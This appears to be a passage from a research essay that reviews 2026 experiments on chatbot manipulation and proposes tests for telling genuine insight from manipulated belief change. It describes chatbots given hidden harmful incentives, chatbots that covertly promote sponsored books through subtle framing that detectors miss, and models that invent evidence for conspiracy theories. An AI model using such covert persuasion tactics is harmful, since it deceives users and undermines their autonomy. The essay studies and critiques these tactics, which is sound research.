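In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) presented PUPPET, a framework for classifying manipulation, and studied everyday requests for advice instead of debates. In their main experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

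Some participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, which was either harmful or prosocial. With a lonely user, for example, a chatbot with a harmful incentive might encourage dependence on itself, while one with a prosocial incentive might encourage healthier ways of coping. Other participants got balanced advice from a chatbot with no hidden incentive. In half of the conditions, the chatbot also used personal information that participants had supplied. Participants' odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the incentive was harmful.

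The prosocial version is a useful test case because the chatbot hid its aim and could use manipulative tactics, but its aim was to help, like that of the relative who faked a cancer diagnosis.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the people whose beliefs had changed most. They calculated nine scores for every conversation. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.137, too weak to reveal much about any one person.

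The tactics may still have had an effect. The researchers measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so someone who moved away from a manipulative chatbot's position counted the same as someone who moved toward it. The detectors may also have missed the tactics. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 100 replies from a similar chatbot and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier that saw only the text barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). If people cannot agree on where the manipulation is, a score meant to measure it is hard to interpret.

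Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. Predicted and actual change had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46. The starting rating may explain part of that success, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

It would be most useful here to know whether people who faced a hidden incentive felt more manipulated than people who got balanced advice. Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had been and whether it had pushed them towards something harmful, but they report no results for either question. They have released their dataset, so others could make the comparison.

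Even then, the answers might depend on what people know about the chatbot as well as how it behaved. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. Telling people that it was an AI made no meaningful difference to how manipulative they found it. People who also saw its instructions, including the one to hide its aim, rated the conversation about 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so low ratings in the other groups partly reflected what people did not know.

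### Influence that people did not notice

Two experiments in 2026 bear more directly on whether people notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". This table shows the results for each way of promoting them. The last column gives the study's score for detecting the promotion, in which anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

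| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| **Search page with sponsored books near the top** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| **Chatbot that listed sponsored books first** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot that promoted sponsored books** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

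Sponsorship was random, so the chatbot's promotion of a book was no evidence that the book was better or would suit the reader. The promotion was an irrelevant influence in Vavova's sense. It was also strong, yet only 22% of the people who faced unlabelled, active promotion noticed any bias. Those who noticed could usually identify the sponsored books, but overall fewer than one in five participants did so.

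By these figures, about 12% of people who used the search page also reported bias, so 88% reported none, compared with 78% of those the chatbot was actively steering. If the search page stands in for fair influence, "I didn't notice any steering" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favor of fair influence. The search page is an imperfect stand-in because it also gave sponsored books better positions, but the placement hardly changed what people chose.

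The chatbots rarely invented facts about the books. They praised the sponsored ones, but the tactics most strongly associated with success were describing the other books flatly and adding caveats about them. Neither tactic is among Google DeepMind's eight cues. A judge looking for fear, guilt and false urgency could find nothing wrong with one of these conversations, though the pattern might be immediately obvious to a reader who compared how the chatbot described all the books.

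After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again. In the groups that had faced active promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five points. Most people who had wanted the book still did, but the number keeping it fell by roughly one in seven. That is some evidence of real interest in the books, but not that the chatbot had helped people choose well, since a person can enjoy a book they would never have picked without the promotion. Most participants in every group also preferred the dollar from the start, so they had little attachment to their book for the disclosure to weaken.

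The second experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), concerned moral judgments. 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They discussed four of the situations with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for a stricter view if it was below. After rating the other four situations, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

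Among the 47 people who completed a follow-up two weeks later, average ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with ratings it had tried to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings of situations people had not discussed hardly changed. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high and low ratings tend to drift by chance, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Their design can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a situation for five minutes, because nobody did that in the control conversations.

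The claim that participants were unaware of the influence is much weaker. Teng and colleagues infer it from the fact that people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone who is openly trying to persuade them, and a study of 53 people could have missed a real difference. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that AI advice that drew on a person's circumstances changed decisions without detectably changing how people rated the AI, yet people reported feeling more influenced by it. People can therefore notice a difference in influence that doesn't show up in their ratings of the AI.

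Researchers could ask participants what they think the chatbot was trying to do, before revealing the answer. The protocol in *AI Watchdog* (2026) goes further by letting participants flag suspicious messages during the conversation and separately recording whether they follow the recommendation. Researchers can then identify people who noticed the manipulation and went along with it anyway, which they couldn't do by measuring only awareness or only belief change.

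### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A test of process has no such threshold, because it depends only on how the influence worked.

The two standards give different results for several of the cases above. A chatbot that lied to a smoker to get him to quit would fail a test of process, but would probably do him no significant harm. The chatbots that promoted random books misled hundreds of people about why they were recommending them, but the worst likely result was a book the person didn't enjoy. A chatbot could also give honest and balanced advice about a risky investment that then ruined someone. The harm would be serious, but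 it would involve no manipulation, so the ban on manipulation would not cover it either.

A legal threshold makes sense because almost every advertisement tries to influence people by something other than reasons, and a ban on all such influence would be impossible to enforce. But small harms can add up when a company serves hundreds of millions of people, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues give for measuring effects below the legal standard.

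Article 50 of the Act does regulate the process. Since August 2026 it has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label modelled on this rule, and it did not reduce persuasion. At least 98% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot even without the label, and the label did not reveal what the chatbot was trying to do.

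Experimenters also cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, so they use invented funds, small bonuses and fictional supplements. Changing many minds in such an experiment does not necessarily mean that a model would break Article 5 in use, and a model that changed few might still seriously harm a vulnerable person over several months.

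## Can evaluations judge belief change that participants call insight?

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how far opinions move, but researchers rarely ask participants whether the change felt like a discovery. One exception is *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in Britain and the United States who had been through a breakup to either a chatbot session or a survey with no conversation, then asked both groups whether they had experienced a sudden insight or "aha moment".

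### A script that leads to insight

The chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a session took about 20 minutes. It first asked for the story of the breakup and looked for discouraging beliefs, such as "I'll never find love again". It then picked one and went through the evidence for and against it. Next, it asked "what if" questions that suggested other explanations, and at the end it helped users put into words what they had realised. Throughout the session, a second call to the model checked the conversation against five milestones, one of which was that the user had stated a new insight or a shift in perspective.

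Among the 203 people who completed the survey immediately afterwards, 61.7% of chatbot users reported an aha moment, compared with 19.3% of controls. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among chatbot users and 3.7 among controls, on a scale from 16 to 64. The difference is fairly large (d = −0.70), but it is based only on the 171 people who answered both times.

Menzel and colleagues estimated how much of the chatbot's benefit came through insight. The chatbot raised the share of people reporting an insight by 44 percentage points, and people who reported one improved by about 4.0 points more than those who did not. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 points, about a third of the total effect of 5.4. But the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot, not to insight, so people who already felt better may have been more likely to report an insight. The control group also had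 nobody to talk to, so part of the benefit may have come from telling the story to something that replied kindly.

The trial shows that a designer can deliberately lead people to report insights, and that those people may be better off. It doesn't show manipulation, since users had signed up for a study of breakups and the script had them weigh evidence on both sides. However, the script also required the model to "identify at least one core limiting belief before moving forward", so the model had to find something to challenge even if a user's gloomy view was accurate.

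One user concluded that "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship", and another that they had been sabotaging themselves. Either could be right, but the trial relied entirely on what participants said, and Menzel and colleagues report no check of whether any insight was true. Feeling better doesn't show that an insight is true, because a comforting mistake can also relieve distress.

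### Telling people how they were influenced

In a disclosure test, researchers tell people how and why they were influenced, then measure whether they still hold the new belief. Two experiments from 2026 are similar, but both gave people the information before or during the conversation.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on chatbot labels, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as an AI. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, and they reported arguing back more in their own minds.

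Advance warning changes how people listen, so this result doesn't show how a warning would affect a belief they had already formed. The remaining 6 points could reflect good arguments or people who paid no attention to the warning. The 6 or 7 points that disappeared may have included some reasonable changes of mind.

Smith and colleagues studied 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began to see labels on its manipulative tactics, with explanations of what each tactic might be for. This group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no labels. Even with the labels, people challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, while they argued with what it said in 28.4%.

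The labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which an outside company would not normally have access to. The aims were all harmful, so the experiment can't show whether labels would have put people off good advice. Afterwards everyone learned the hidden aim, and the researchers asked them to rate the advice again. Asking them to rate the belief again would have made this a proper disclosure test.

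A third experiment, reported in *Just the facts*, had a different result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue against conspiracy theories with 1,297 people, in eight versions of the conversation. GPT-4 still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds. It had no effect only when it had to persuade them without giving counterevidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such conversations also reduce belief when people think they are talking to a human.

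Perhaps changes of mind survive a warning only when they rest on evidence. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, which is more alarming than learning that it was meant to persuade. They were also discussing policy questions, which facts often cannot settle. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would have to give the same warning in both kinds of conversation.

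#### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Even a disclosure made afterwards can be hard to interpret. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some students that they had been right about 24 of 25 pairs, and others only 10. They then explained that they had made up the scores in advance. Students who had heard a high score still rated their ability higher than those who had heard a low one.

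A likely reason is that students who believed they had done well thought of explanations, such as being good at reading people, that still seemed true after the score was discredited. Someone who accepts a forged study about past lives may likewise search their memory for confirming experiences and still count them as evidence after learning of the forgery. In a second experiment, telling students about this tendency generally corrected their mistaken views of themselves.

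After disclosure, a person can therefore keep a belief because they have other good evidence for it, like the smoker whose relative faked a cancer diagnosis, or keep it even though its only support is gone. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a comparison group. In a hypothetical experiment, a chatbot gives one group sound evidence plus a forged study, and the comparison group hears only the sound evidence.

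| | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| **Before the conversation** | 50% |
| **After sound evidence and a forged study** | 80% |
| **After learning that the study was forged** | 68% |
| **Comparison group, after sound evidence only** | 60% |

The first group's confidence rose by 30 points, and disclosure removed 12 of them. Sound evidence alone would have produced 10 of the remaining 18, so the other 8 are perseverance. Without the comparison group, all 18 might look like a response to good evidence.

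### True claims against false ones

*Truth discrimination* is how much further people move towards true claims than towards false ones under the same method of influence. Suppose two chatbots each argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, and 60% of people in every group report an insight.

| | Movement towards true claims | Movement towards false claims | Truth discrimination |
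|---|---|---|---|
| **Method A** | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| **Method B** | 12 points | 2 points | 10 points |

The methods would score equally well in an evaluation that used only true claims, or in one that counted reports of insight. But Method A shifts people's beliefs almost as far toward false claims as toward true ones.

The harm this does depends on how often the chatbot argues for the truth. If *T* is the movement towards true claims, *F* is the movement towards false ones, and *p* is the share of the chatbot's claims that are true, then the average movement towards the truth is:

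pT − (1 − p)F

This is zero when p = F / (T + F). Method A therefore brings people closer to the truth on average only if more than 48% of the claims it argues for are true (11 / 23), while method B needs only 14% (2 / 14). A third method that moved people 30 points towards true claims and 20 towards false ones would have the same truth discrimination as B but would need 40%, so researchers should report both movements as well as the difference between them.

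Defences against persuasion need the same test. If a warning halved all of method B's influence, truth discrimination would fall from 10 to 5, because people would also accept fewer true claims. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training, to teach them how such models come to be persuasive. In a study of 274 people, the exercise lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. A chatbot raising money for a children's charity and one that wanted money for no stated cause both succeeded less often, so the exercise increased resistance but didn't necessarily improve judgment.

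#### Conspiracy theories in both directions

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can correct beliefs. In the study, GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it and responded to the particular evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later.

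Phelan later announced in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that *Science* was examining the study because participants were screened inconsistently and the public data contained stray rows. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, posted in September 2026, include complete ratings from 2,044 people and still show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

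That study pushed people in only one direction, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tried both. In these, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it, and in three of the experiments they allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so moving away from a theory usually meant moving towards the truth. The last column gives a rough measure of truth discrimination.

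| Chatbot | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with safeguards removed** | 13.6 points towards it | 12.1 points away | −1.5 |
| **Standard GPT-4o** | 11.9 towards | 12.9 away | 1.0 |
| **GPT-4o told to argue accurately** | 4.6 towards | 11.0 away | 6.4 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 23.2 towards | 17.1 away | −6.1 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 16.1 towards | 25.3 away | 9.2 |
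| **Grok 4** | 20.9 towards | 18.5 away | −2.4 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. A seventh chatbot, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them. When it was supposed to promote a theory, people ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

Part of GPT-4o's improvement in the third row also came from its failure to follow instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it did not try, and those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, the gap shrank to 3.1 points. Accurate statements could still mislead people if the chatbot chose them selectively.

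People's opinions of the chatbots did little to distinguish those that argued for a theory from those that argued against one. In the first experiment, people who heard arguments for a theory rated the arguments as stronger than those who heard arguments against one (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also learned more that was new to them, found the chatbot more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Both groups thought the chatbot about equally unbiased, even though it had misled the people who heard arguments for a theory. A pooled analysis of the four experiments found higher overall ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theories, so it isn't clear which kind people prefer.

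The size of the change may be more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of the true direction. The scale may explain part of this difference. Participants started between 25 and 75, with an average of 55, so probably fewer of them had room to rise by 40 points than to fall by 40.

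In the fourth experiment, people also wrote social media posts about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for one never raised that share by more than 9 points. The same gap appeared among people whose beliefs had not changed, so people may have been protecting their reputations rather than sensing that they had been misled.

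None of this shows that the process was fair. Even when the first chatbot argued against the theories, 11.8% of its supporting claims were false, so some people probably reached a more accurate view through false evidence. The experiments also cannot show whether more accurate beliefs felt like insights, because Costello and colleagues did not ask about aha moments. The breakup trial did measure insight, but not whether the insights were true.

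### Counterevidence and the opposing case

After these conversations, everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read that the chatbot might have lied. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour had risen from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%. In the first experiment, average belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

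After the correction, belief fell below where it began. Cancelling the false evidence should only have returned belief to about that level, so the correction was probably persuasive in its own right. Researchers took no rating between the written warning and the rebuttal, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and they still held their new view afterward. A good test should produce this pattern, in which people drop false beliefs and keep truer ones. However, GPT-4o may have supported the accurate view in both groups. If so, the result can't show whether people would have noticed the difference for themselves.

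A stricter test would give participants a strong objection and a weak one without saying which is which. If their confidence falls by 20 points after the strong objection and 3 after the weak one, they are responding to the quality of the evidence. If it falls by 10 after either, they may be giving way to anyone who disagrees. Experts who don't know what the chatbot said should choose the objections, since researchers might otherwise pick ones they know the chatbot has answered.

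*Stating the opposing case* is harder to score. One method is the economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test", in which people write the best case for a view they reject, and judges who hold that view try to tell these statements from those of real supporters. Articulate people will do well however they were persuaded, so participants should also write a statement before the conversation. A lower score afterwards would suggest that the chatbot had weakened their understanding of the opposing view.

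The exercise itself can change people's minds. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias in how they judged evidence. So the exercise, like asking people for their reasons, should come after the confidence rating. A chatbot could also coach people on weak objections, so judges need to look at both which arguments the writers chose and how fluently they presented them.

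### Asking again later

A delayed follow-up gives people time to sleep, talk to friends and look things up. A month after the breakup trial, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among chatbot users and 7.3 among controls. The gap had narrowed (d = −0.26) mainly because the controls kept recovering. Perhaps the chatbot helped people reach the same level of recovery sooner.

A belief can last without being warranted. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgments, changes lasted at least two weeks even though the chatbot had chosen which side to argue based only on each person's starting rating. People can also forget good evidence and return to their old view. Comparing how fast true and false beliefs fade would be more informative, but Costello and colleagues could not do this because they had to correct the false beliefs before participants left.

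A retest can also include new cases. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, people talked with a chatbot about conspiracy theories surrounding the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, within days of the event. Two months later, people who had these conversations were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a new event. They may have learned a better way to assess such claims, or just become more suspicious of all conspiracy theories. Adding a few real conspiracies to the retest would help distinguish between these explanations.

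### A study that combines the tests

A single study could measure insight, truth and process. Researchers would choose questions that experts have settled but most people can't answer, then randomly assign the chatbot to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. Testing both right and wrong answers to each question ensures that the true claims aren't simply easier to believe.

The method would vary too. In the *open-argument* groups, the chatbot would state its aim, use accurate evidence, present the main evidence against its side and invite objections. In the *hidden-persuasion* groups, it would conceal its aim and could invent evidence. Half of the people in each group would have an ordinary conversation, and half would have one scripted to end with a stated realisation, as in the breakup trial. That makes eight groups, plus a control group that discusses something unrelated. The study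 would have seven steps:

1. Participants rate their confidence in an answer, give their reasons and write down what would change their minds. They also state the best case for each side.
2. They talk to the chatbot or, in the control group, have the unrelated conversation.
3. They rate their confidence again before anyone asks for their arguments. Then they say whether they had an insight, whether they felt pressure and what they think the chatbot was trying to do.
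4. A random half state the case against their current view, and judges who don't know their group score it.
5. Everyone reads an objection, strong for some and weak for others, and rates their confidence again.
6. A random half learn what instructions the chatbot had, with no rebuttal, before everyone gives another rating. Comparison with the other half shows what disclosure did.
7. Everyone receives a full correction. Researchers contact them again a month later.

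Researchers could check the transcript to see whether the chatbot gave people the kind of evidence they had said in the first step would change their minds. If someone later credits an argument for their change of mind that isn't in the transcript, their explanation deserves less trust.

To see how the results could help, consider these invented figures for the share of people in four groups who show each marker.

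| Marker | Open argument, right answer | Open argument, wrong answer | Hidden persuasion, right answer | Hidden persuasion, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports an insight** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Can state the opposing case** | 60% | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| **Stays confident after a strong objection** | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Comparing the first and last columns gives likelihood ratios of 1 for insight, 2.4 for stating the opposing case and 3 for confidence after the objection. The last two measure different things. Participants are twice as likely to be able to state the opposing case after open argument as after hidden persuasion, and whether their answer is right makes little difference. Their confidence after the objection depends only on whether the answer is right.

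To assess whether beliefs are warranted as well as correct, judges could read each transcript and decide whether a careful person with the same information should have reached the same answer.

A study like this would need to be large. With 500 people in each group and 60% of them reporting an insight, the 95% confidence interval for a ratio of 1 would run from about 0.90 to 1.11, narrow enough to conclude that insight reports are nearly useless for telling two groups apart. Nine groups of that size would require 4,500 people, slightly more than Costello and colleagues recruited for their four experiments.

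### Insights with no answer key

Many of the insights people care about concern questions without settled answers, such as whether to forgive a former partner or whether their life has a purpose. Truth discrimination has no meaning for such questions unless researchers first decide which answers are true, and they could easily build their own values into the score.

Some insights can be partly checked. "He was unfaithful, so I deserve better" combines a claim about events with a judgment about what follows. Messages or other people might confirm the claim. To test the judgment, an interviewer can ask whether the person would say the same to a friend in the same position, or whether it fits values they wrote down before the conversation. A mismatch might mean that the chatbot pushed them into a judgment they don't really accept, but it could also reflect real moral learning.

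Researchers can also test insights by leading different people towards opposite conclusions. One script might lead people to conclude that they usually give up on hobbies too early, and another that they usually persist too long. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to each script, and 60 in each group have the intended insight. The two conclusions can't both be true of the same person, and random assignment makes the groups roughly alike, so at most about 100 of the 120 insights can be correct. If people were equally likely to have the insight whether or not it was true of them, about half of the insights would be wrong.

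Researchers can use this test without knowing the correct answer, and it shows how readily a method can produce either conclusion. It doesn't identify which of the 120 people are mistaken. When a question has several reasonable answers, even opposite insights may both be defensible, and researchers would learn only that the chatbot strongly influenced which one people reached.

### Short sessions and false insights

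The typical conspiracy conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes, while many people who developed delusions had talked to a chatbot for weeks. A short session may miss influence that builds up slowly and the chance to recover between sessions. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Results from people trying an unfamiliar chatbot might therefore not apply to people who use one every night.

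Researchers could instead give volunteers different versions of an everyday chatbot for several months, one of them less inclined to agree with users. They could record the volunteers' beliefs each week and stop if someone became distressed or cut off from others. This would be safer than trying to make people believe false things, because it would compare an ordinary product with a more cautious one.

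Studies that deliberately produce a false insight risk leaving some participants convinced of it. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and the corrections worked well on average, but a few people may still have left convinced. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's results suggest that simply announcing the deception may not be enough. Researchers should also explain how discredited beliefs persist, check each participant's belief before they leave, and offer help to anyone whose belief has not returned to normal. Participants may also lose general trust in AI, which fell in both of Smith and colleagues' groups after people learned what the chatbot had been doing.

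A more specific warning would respect participants more, but it might remove the effect under study, as it partly did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. As a compromise, researchers could tell people in advance that some conversations in a series will mislead them, without saying which. People could then decide whether to take part, though those who do may be more suspicious than usual.

Some false insights are too harmful for researchers to produce, even if they correct them ten minutes later, such as a participant "realising" that a parent abused them or that their medicine is poison. Obscure questions about geography or history are much safer, and the anagram experiments suggest that people can have misplaced insights about those too. But a marker that works for such questions would still need testing on people like Nadia, the nurse who joined a movement after a burnout course, because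 her friends, her habits and her explanation for her divorce depend on what she believes. That testing would require studies that follow changes of mind researchers did not cause.
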